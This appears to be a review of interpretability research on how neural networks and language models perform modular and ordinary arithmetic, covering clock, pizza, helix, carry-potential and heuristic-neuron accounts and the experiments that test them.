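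cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the clock score, which is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two depend on the phase and can favour wrong answers, but they cancel when the phases balance. This cancellation is the majority vote, and three squaring neurons at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to produce it. The majority vote explanation uses the same doubled phases as the numerical integral, but shows that the phases don't have to be evenly spread as long as the unwanted terms add up to zero.

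The factor in front does not depend on the phase, so it can't cancel in this way. He and colleagues proved that, with all frequencies equally represented, it creates smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 12, gets 10.5 units, while 6 and 18 get 4.75 each and all other candidates get −1. The clock formula would produce only the peak at 12. This also gives another view of the correction that Yip and colleagues found. By the formula for multiplying cosines,

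−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = −½ [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))],

so the correction subtracts from the scores of exactly these two wrong answers.

He and colleagues tested the role of ReLU by replacing it in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. This is because ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x terms cancel across neurons with balanced phases. The experiment is good evidence that the network relies on the absolute-value term. Both the vote and integral accounts predict this result, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

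In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give a more abstract account of how the frequencies combine, comparing the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second allows 4, 9 or 14, so the number must be 14. The theorem guarantees a unique answer like this whenever the divisors share no factors and multiply to the modulus, here 15.

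A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful divisors, so McCracken and colleagues replace the lists with what they call approximate cosets. Each is a list of numbers that are neighbours on the circle at one frequency, such as 29, 37 and 45 at frequency 14. Only the right answer scores highly at every frequency, so near misses cancel out, as Nanda and colleagues had described. However, the definition is loose, because it allows a list of any length and any neuron with a wave-shaped response meets it.

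The account is more informative about the number of frequencies. If a network's frequencies are random, the paper's theorem implies that four are enough at modulus 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other candidate by at least a tenth of its own score. At modulus 1,130, six are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks followed this pattern, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. Those used every available frequency, as He and colleagues' networks did, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

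The remainder theorem also suggests that networks should prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, since these give exact lists. At modulus 66, every type of network McCracken and colleagues tested showed this preference. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that didn't divide the modulus.

The accounts answer different questions, so different observations would count against them.

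| Account | What it explains | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | How attention computes the sum before the MLP layer | Neuron inputs that form a disc or torus |
| Pizza | What the MLP layer receives and produces | At a single frequency, a right-answer logit that doesn't depend on a − b |
| Numerical integration | How neurons double the angle | Output phases that are not twice the input phases |
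| Majority vote | How the neurons' errors cancel | Phases that leave the unwanted terms in place |
| Approximate remainders | How frequencies single out one answer | A number of frequencies that grows in proportion to the modulus |

The explanations in the last four rows can all be true of the same fixed-attention network. Only the clock and pizza explanations compete directly, and the inputs to the neurons mostly support the pizza.

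### Disputes over other groups

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to reorder five objects also form a group, where combining means carrying out one reordering after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of such groups and proposed a generalised clock as the explanation. In their account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It scores each candidate answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for "a combined with b, then undo c", which is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

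In the network they studied most closely, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits that these matrices explained reduced the loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. Almost all neurons sorted the reorderings into classes. For example, one neuron might detect whether the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5. The first reordering can put object 1 in any of five places, and the second can move an object to place 5 from any of five places. The neuron assigns a number to each of these options, so that the two numbers add up to zero when the places match. Its input is therefore zero if object 1 ends up in place 5, and positive or negative otherwise.

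A single ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together the two compute an absolute value. Stander and colleagues reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network. Across 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared classes produces logits that correlate with the matrix scores, so the good fit that Chughtai and colleagues found was compatible with both explanations.

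Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to derive guarantees of a network's accuracy from the class-based account and similar explanations. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that those explanations left out details that the network's correct answers depend on.

Sometimes two networks appear to use different algorithms only because of how researchers describe them. Earlier work reported that networks use all frequencies for multiplication modulo a prime, but only a few for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that this difference came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is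 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are listed in order of their exponents, multiplication becomes addition around a circle, and a few clear frequencies appear in the network.

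## How language models represent numbers

The networks described so far learned only to combine two elements of a group. A pretrained language model learns addition as a small part of learning to predict text, and it learns ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around at 113. Researchers have traced where such models carry information about numbers and how they represent it, but it has been harder to show that the models rely on those representations.

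### Whole numbers and single digits

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, every whole number up to 520 is a single token. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 530 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1 8B. These tokens have no visible digits, so the model has to learn how the numbers are related, as the modular-addition network does, but it can learn this from how people use numbers in text. Single tokens make the model easier to study, because each operand (each number to be added) is at one position and the whole answer is one prediction.

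Other models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, split numbers into digits. The difficulty is that they write answers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The model must work out that the tens column carries 1 before it writes the 6 in 123 + 392 + 136 = 651.

### How the operands reach the last position

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used activation patching to trace the operands through GPT-J. They took pairs of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" that differed only in the operands, patched the output of one attention or MLP layer at one position, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other question's answer.

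The effect was large in the first MLP layer at the operands' positions, and at the last position in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that the model first processes each number at its own position, then uses attention to copy it to the end of the prompt, and computes the answer there. Information about the operator took a similar route.

A layer could have a large effect because it carries the operands or because it carries the result. To tell which, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of problems that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. At the last position, the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from MLP layers in the second half of the model fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same. So the attention layers carry the operands,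 and the late MLP layers add information about the result. Three other models showed the same drop.

In *All for One* (2025), Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues tested how little information a model needs to move between positions. They studied sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The average for "42" preserves what the model computes about 42 and about the format of the problem, but contains nothing about the other numbers in a particular problem. In the next two layers, only the last position could collect information from the others, and in the remaining layers it could use only what it had already collected.

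This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved, even though it could not add A and B at an earlier position and bring in C later. Removing 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers still left accuracy at 95.5%. Three of the remaining heads attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

The reduced model shows that this route is sufficient, but not that the full model relies on it. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also tested the full model by blocking the last position from attending to the operands in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15, counting from 0, sharply reduced performance on every task, so the full model does depend on that layer. The reduced model kept 85% of the full model's correct answers on A + B and 71% on A × B, but at most 2% on word problems about cookies or on short Python programs. The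 best comparable reductions of Pythia and GPT-J needed seven or eight transfer layers and kept only 62% and 65% on A + B.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the operands more directly. They used a method called the logit lens, applying the unembedding to the last position's vector after each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In 64% of problems, exactly one of the two operands ever became the top prediction. The model usually answered correctly, so it must have had both operands, one of them in a form the lens doesn't show.

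The lens also made information about the operator appear to arrive later than it did. The plus sign became readable at layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 14 with the output from a subtraction problem, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%, so the information was already present more than twenty layers before the lens could read it as a word.

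### Lines, digits and waves

A vector could represent the number 57 in several ways. The simplest is a line, where the vector moves further in one direction as the number grows. Another is to store the digits 5 and 7 separately, such as by positions on two circles with ten places each. A third is a set of waves, as in the modular-addition network, with periods that suit decimal numbers. A wave's period is how far one has to count before it repeats. A wave with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with period 10 follows the last digit.

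These proposals overlap. Any function of a number's last digit can be written as a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, so we would also expect to find such waves if the model stored last digits.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found waves in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. They calculated what each layer added to the logit of every candidate answer. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers favoured numbers near the correct answer, 108, and the one in layer 33 favoured even numbers. Nearly all the attention layers favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. Dividing by 10, for example, gives the numbers ending in 8. Across the test problems, the strongest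 short waves had periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Slow waves give the rough size of the answer, and fast waves narrow it down to the exact number. A wave with period 520 has such a flat peak that it barely separates 108 from 107. A wave with period 2 separates them completely but has the same value at 108 and 8.

To see which waves the model needs, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. Removing the slow waves from the attention layers or the fast waves from the MLP layers did not hurt performance. So although the preference for even numbers in MLP layer 33 is clearly visible in the logits, the model does not need it. It does need the slow waves from the MLP layers and the fast waves from the attention layers.

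The fast waves came from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same network on addition from a random start, it used only slow waves and was less accurate. When they gave an untrained network the number embeddings of a pretrained model, it learned to add perfectly. Nanda and colleagues' small networks, however, learned their waves from a random start. A likely reason is that in ordinary addition a network can get fairly close using rough size alone and may then stop improving, while in modular addition, where 112 + 1 is 0, rough size is useless.

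### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the waves into one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Their proposal is that the vector at the position of a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · B(a), where
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

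B(a) is a list of nine values, and the matrix C turns it into a full activation vector (4,096 entries in GPT-J). With a single period of 10, the formula describes a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn, on which 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another. The full version has four circles that share one upward direction. The number 57 is 180 degrees round the period-2 circle, 144 round the period-5 circle, 252 round the period-10 circle and about 205 round the period-100 circle.

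The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. In GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 360, periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out, but the peak at 2 disappeared when the researchers included 361. They chose the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The case for the helix therefore depends on interventions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number's position with either the real vector for the right number or an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. For comparison, they also tested approximations using a polynomial in the first number, a, and the top nine principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

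| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real vector, more than a generic summary with the same number of dimensions did. It also worked for numbers left out when fitting C, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, or something very close to it, when it adds. For division, multiplication and solving for x, the generic summary did better than the helix, so the vectors must contain something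 useful that the formula misses.

A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very well, with an R² of 0.997. But for answers below 100, adding positions along the line gives the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right over 80% of the time. In the patching test, the four circles without the line still scored 6.83 on addition. The line may matter more for the answer than for the operands, because a sum can reach 198 and the four circles don't distinguish 37 from 137.

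The helix also appears at the last position. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' effect there, and 11 of those 20 copied the operands' helices, mostly in layers 9 to 14. In later layers, a helix for the sum a + b fits the vector well, and at some layers it fits better than 27 principal components do. The fit was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this model also adds in other ways.

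### Testing the shapes

Kumar and colleagues studied the vector at the final equals sign in the same three models, using two-digit addition and multiplication. They defined 108 quantities, including the operands, their digits, the carries and the answer. They examined each quantity in all three models, at five layers and with three ways of preparing the activations, for a total of 4,860 combinations. For each combination they asked whether the quantity can be read from the vector, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the model's answer depends on it.

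Without any preparation of the activations, 89% of combinations were readable, meaning they passed a test against shuffled labels. But the directions for different quantities overlapped more than expected by chance in roughly 80% to 90% of pairs, so what looks like reading one quantity may be reading another.

The researchers compared a line, a circle, a helix with one period and three more complicated shapes. They accepted a shape only if the data favoured it over a smooth curve by at least about 150 to 1. In 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons they selected a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. In another 230 they selected a torus, which here means two circles with different periods, and in two they selected the plain helix.

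This corrects the earlier picture less than the count suggests. A ribbon is the one-period helix with two extra terms, the cosine and the sine each multiplied by the size of the number. The torus has the same form as two of Kantamneni and Tegmark's four circles without the line. The comparison left out their full four-period helix and used vectors from the last position, which already contain information about the answer. Still, the finding that a single plain spiral is too simple at that position is well supported.

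A larger correction came from checking whether each shape belonged to the quantity itself or was inherited from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. If the vector represents 21 in an orderly way, the last digit will also appear to have an orderly shape, even if the model never represents it separately. Kumar and colleagues listed such related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the vectors and fitted the shapes again. By their rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited. The operands, their digits and the intermediate sums sometimes had shapes of their own, but the digits of the answer and the carries had none in any of 217 cases.

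The rule is strict. A shape counts as a quantity's own only if the evidence for it grows after the removal, so a shape that survived in weakened form would count as inherited. The 81% is therefore better read as a warning about probes than as an estimate of how many quantities the models fail to represent.

Finally, the researchers replaced parts of the vector with their average and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing all the directions from which a quantity could be read reduced accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Replacing only the directions that its shape occupies, at most five, reduced it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. The shapes therefore affect the output, though less in Llama, where the share was 42%. The effects were usually largest in the middle layers and almost absent at layer 4, which fits the patching experiments, in which the operands reach the last position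 only around the middle of the model.

The model was about as likely to use a shape whether or not it belonged to its quantity. Removing the shape noticeably changed the right answer's logit in 41% of the cases where the quantity had its own shape and in 42% of the cases where it did not. Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations met all four criteria.

### Carries in long sums

Helices for whole numbers can't fully explain how models that read digits one at a time represent numbers. In *The Shape of Addition* (June 2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They focused on the vector in the last of its 36 layers just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer.

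These vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, they separate according to the carry from the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If the digits in a column add up to 11, for example, the model should write 1, 2 or 3 depending on the carry, and the vectors for these cases lie along a path linking one cluster to the next. Most mistakes occur when the vector lies between clusters, and 93% of the mistakes at this digit were off by exactly one.

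Wen and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the carry potential, Φ. It is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. The proposal is that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the typical size of the error, the chance of a wrong carry is

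Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With the fitted value σ ≈ 0.05, the chance is about 16% at Φ = 1.95 and practically zero at Φ = 1.5.

The measured error rates follow this curve fairly well (R² = 0.80), with peaks near whole numbers. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed the same pattern. With five numbers to add instead of three, σ rose to 0.25, and at that level even the safest values of Φ carry a nearly 5% risk of error. But the curve alone doesn't prove that the model computes a continuous Φ, because a model that used only the one or two columns to the right and guessed the rest would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers.

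Simple probes on the same vector recovered the digit the model was about to write in 98.8% of cases, the last digit of the column sum in 98.6%, the carry in 96.8% and the correct answer in 94.9%. Wen and colleagues used two probes, one for the column sum and one for Φ, to override the model's digit whenever it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The carry is the weaker of the two signals, since the share reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and read only the column sum from the vector, but 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and read the carry.

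This correction shows only that the information is present, though the paper counts it as causal evidence for its geometry. The probes do the last step of the addition outside the model, which never uses their readings. A more relevant test pushed vectors along the path from "4 with carry 1" to "5 with carry 2". Two wrong answers near the boundary changed to the right digit after small pushes of 0.1 and 0.3, while two correct ones far from it needed pushes of about 0.5 to change. But this test intervenes in the last layer, where only the unembedding remains, so moving a vector from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5 should raise the logit of 5 however the model computed the carry.

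## How language models compute a sum

A pretrained model could find the sum of two numbers by running one procedure that works for every pair, by combining many partial rules that each narrow down the answer, or by recalling sums from its training text. Accuracy alone doesn't show which method it uses. Llama3-8B answers 97% of additions of two numbers from 0 to 300 correctly, but there are only 90,601 such problems, and its training text may contain many of them.

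### Neurons as partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons to explain how models do arithmetic. They tested four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching confirmed the route Stolfo and colleagues had found, from attention heads to late MLP layers at the last position. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication needed twenty. A simple classifier could read the answer only at the last position from layer 16 on.

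The researchers then patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. The researchers plotted the activity of each of these neurons for all pairs of operands and applied the unembedding to its output vector to see which numbers it makes more likely. They sorted the neurons into five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
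|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in an interval | Favours answers from 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Favours 192, 384, 288 and other multiples of 8 |
| Pattern | An operand or the answer contains certain digits | Favours 164, 163, 464 and 363 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Favours 0 in subtraction |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | Favours 4, 5 and 7 |

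Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". Neurons that respond to the answer usually raise the logits of matching numbers directly, while those that respond to one operand often pass information to later layers.

Several neurons can together compute that 226 − 68 is 158, even if none does so alone. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 gets all three contributions. The numbers 168 and 155 get two each, so 158 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as either. With five neurons of each kind, the logit gap would be 5 and 158 would be about 148 times as likely.

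To label neurons automatically, the researchers compared the problems each rule covers with the same number of problems on which a neuron had its strongest effect. The neuron got the rule's label if at least 60% of the problems matched. This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. However, the researchers had compiled the rules by looking at neurons, and the list was long, with intervals of several lengths and remainders for eleven divisors. The result therefore shows that most of these neurons respond in a recognisable way, but a label can still miss much of what a neuron does.

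Ablation gives better evidence that the neurons matter. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that type's rule fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. They also chose neurons for each problem separately, using only the rules that fit its operands and answer. Switching these off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

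This second test relies partly on the correct answer, since it removes neurons that favour 158 and then checks whether the model still answers 158. It confirms that these neurons produce the output, but shows less about how they detect that the answer is near 158.

The model's mistakes are more likely to come from rules that apply too weakly than from a lack of matching rules. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower.

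Pythia's training history shows no sign that the heuristics replaced memorised sums. From step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, the neurons in the final set already supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Pythia could still have memorised sums before then, as the small network of Nanda and colleagues did at first.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In two companion papers, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, computed a single sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many behaviours. Because single neurons often mix unrelated features, the researchers built attribution graphs, which show how features in a simplified copy of the model influence one another on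 one prompt.

To make the copy, the researchers replaced the MLP neurons with 30 million features, trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs with only a few active at a time (235 per token on average). For each prompt, they fixed the attention weights at the real model's values and added an error term wherever the copy's MLP outputs differed from the real ones, so that the copy gives exactly the same answer. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activity times a connecting weight. The arrows in the graph represent these contributions. Finally, the researchers removed the features with little influence and grouped similar ones by hand.

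For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

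The two paths together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method has no separate carrying step. Adding the columns of 36 and 59 without a carry would give 85, but the size estimate rules this out because 85 is 7 away from 92, while 95 is only 3 away. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, but if it is further off, the answer will be wrong by ten.

The feature for 6 and 9 is an entry in a small lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step before it can represent the sum. A feature adds a contribution u from the first number to a contribution v from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both positive. Their total equals u(1) + v(3) plus u(2) + v(4), so at least one of those sums must also be positive,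 and the feature wrongly activates for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for one particular pair avoids the problem, and a later feature can combine the features for all the pairs whose sums end in 5.

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a complete table of last digits has only 100 entries. Haiku recalls single-digit addition and combines it with a rough estimate, which lets it compute sums that may not have been in its training data.

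To check the graph against the real model, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features. Reversing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. This match may be partly luck, because reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. But both wrong answers kept the tens digit, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

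The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence against the idea that Haiku stores "36 + 59 = 95" as a fact, since the same part of the calculation works in a sentence that contains neither 59 nor a plus sign.

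### What the model said, and what the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before. Haiku's description of the units step is roughly right, but the graph shows no carry. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Its accurate description of how people add is therefore poor evidence of its own method.

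The graph also has gaps. The copy's reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, relative to the size of the outputs it was trained to match. The error terms make up for this on any given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Because the researchers fixed the attention weights, the graph can't explain why the heads attend to the operands. The simplified diagram also leaves out necessary features that seemed uninteresting, such as those for "this is a math problem".

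The papers report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are successes. The two paths for 36 + 59 are well supported because changing them in the real model had the expected effects. The absence of a carry is less certain because the error terms could hide one.

### Partial rules or a rotating helix

The heuristic account seems to conflict with that of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who argue that models add by rotating a helix, a method they call the clock algorithm. They propose that MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine the helices of the operands into a helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this into logits. They consider the presence of a helix for a + b compelling evidence that the model uses this algorithm.

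A helix for the sum in GPT-J shows that the model has added the numbers, but not how. The clock and pizza algorithms both end with such a helix, so the model's MLP layers could be using either algorithm or a different one.

The two accounts also overlap. Fast waves can pick out a number's last digit and slow waves its rough size, so we'd expect neurons that read a helix to look roughly like modulo and range heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of Haiku's features respond like the neurons in the helix study. Other important features respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern that a few waves can't describe.

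The data therefore rule out only the extreme versions of each account. A helix alone can't explain features for leading digits, and the rules aren't a random assortment, because many share the same periods. The two studies also tested partly different problems. GPT-J solved most of the small sums in the helix study but only 23% of sums with operands up to 300 in the heuristics study, which then analysed the problems the model got right. Turning an operand's helix by small amounts might distinguish the accounts. If the model adds by rotation, the answer should move in step with the helix, whereas neurons with separate rules might switch on and off at different points.

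A model may also use different methods for different sums. Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B and found that the right answer to sums below 100 began to appear at layer 26 and was the top prediction by about layer 33. For larger sums, the right answer appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer, 44. The model may recall the smaller sums from memory, or it may use the same calculation for both and finish sooner on the smaller ones.

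### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If the heuristic neurons are a general tool for arithmetic, they should work however the problem is phrased. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama-3 models by posing the same problems as equations, short word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the phrasing. On one set of multiplications, Llama-3-8B solved 75% when they were written as equations, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

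The researchers ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format and kept those that were important in all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and removing them quickly destroyed it. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Using the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

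Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it seems. These neurons raise the logit of the answer, so copying their activity from a run that produced 95 may just copy the answer 95, whatever went wrong earlier in the failed run. The experiment does show that the formats share the last stage of the calculation. Earlier stages probably differ, since the reduced model of Mamidanna and colleagues could add bare numbers but failed on word problems and code.

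The neurons' labels were also less stable than their importance. In Llama-3-8B, on average, only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, though the sets usually overlapped. The share was highest for addition, at 54%, and lowest for multiplication, at 20%.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Each circuit consisted of the 2.5% of connections with the most influence on the answer, and they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were fairly interchangeable. A circuit for only spelling out the expression was different, even though it receives the same input. Arithmetic circuits did poorly on grammar tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", and grammar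 circuits did poorly on arithmetic.

People learn to work out 6 + 2 * 5 by identifying 2 * 5 as the term to calculate first. In the models, the circuit that identifies this term and the circuit that does the arithmetic could not fully do each other's tasks. This fits the heuristic account, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't work through such expressions step by step. The separation between arithmetic and language is less clear-cut than these results suggest, because even related tasks shared few connections and the study used only one method of finding circuits. A few shared connections could also matter more than their number implies.

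### Carries and long multiplication

When a model adds two small numbers, a rough estimate can take the place of a carry, but this works less well in longer calculations, as the carry errors in Qwen3-4B showed. GPT-NeoX-20B adds two numbers well, but Baeumel and colleagues found that it solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48.

Multiplication is harder still, because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. Write the digits of the two numbers from right to left as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The digit c_k of the product comes from

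t_k = (sum of all a_i · b_j with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1
c_k = last digit of t_k
carry to position k + 1 = t_k ÷ 10, rounded down.

For 36 × 59, t₀ = 6 × 9 = 54, which gives the digit 4 and a carry of 5. Next, t₁ = 6 × 5 + 3 × 9 + 5 = 62, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 6. Then t₂ = 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a leading 2, so the product is 2,124. With four-digit numbers, the digit c₃ depends on ten products, four directly and six through the carry.

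In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A network with two layers and four heads per layer, trained only on questions and answers, got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products. It learned the first two digits and the last digit early and the third digit later, but it never learned the other four. A network with 12 layers did no better.

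The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the working, which for 36 × 59 would be 324 + 1,800. The researchers then removed eight tokens of working after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The trained network writes only the answer, so it must do the whole calculation internally.

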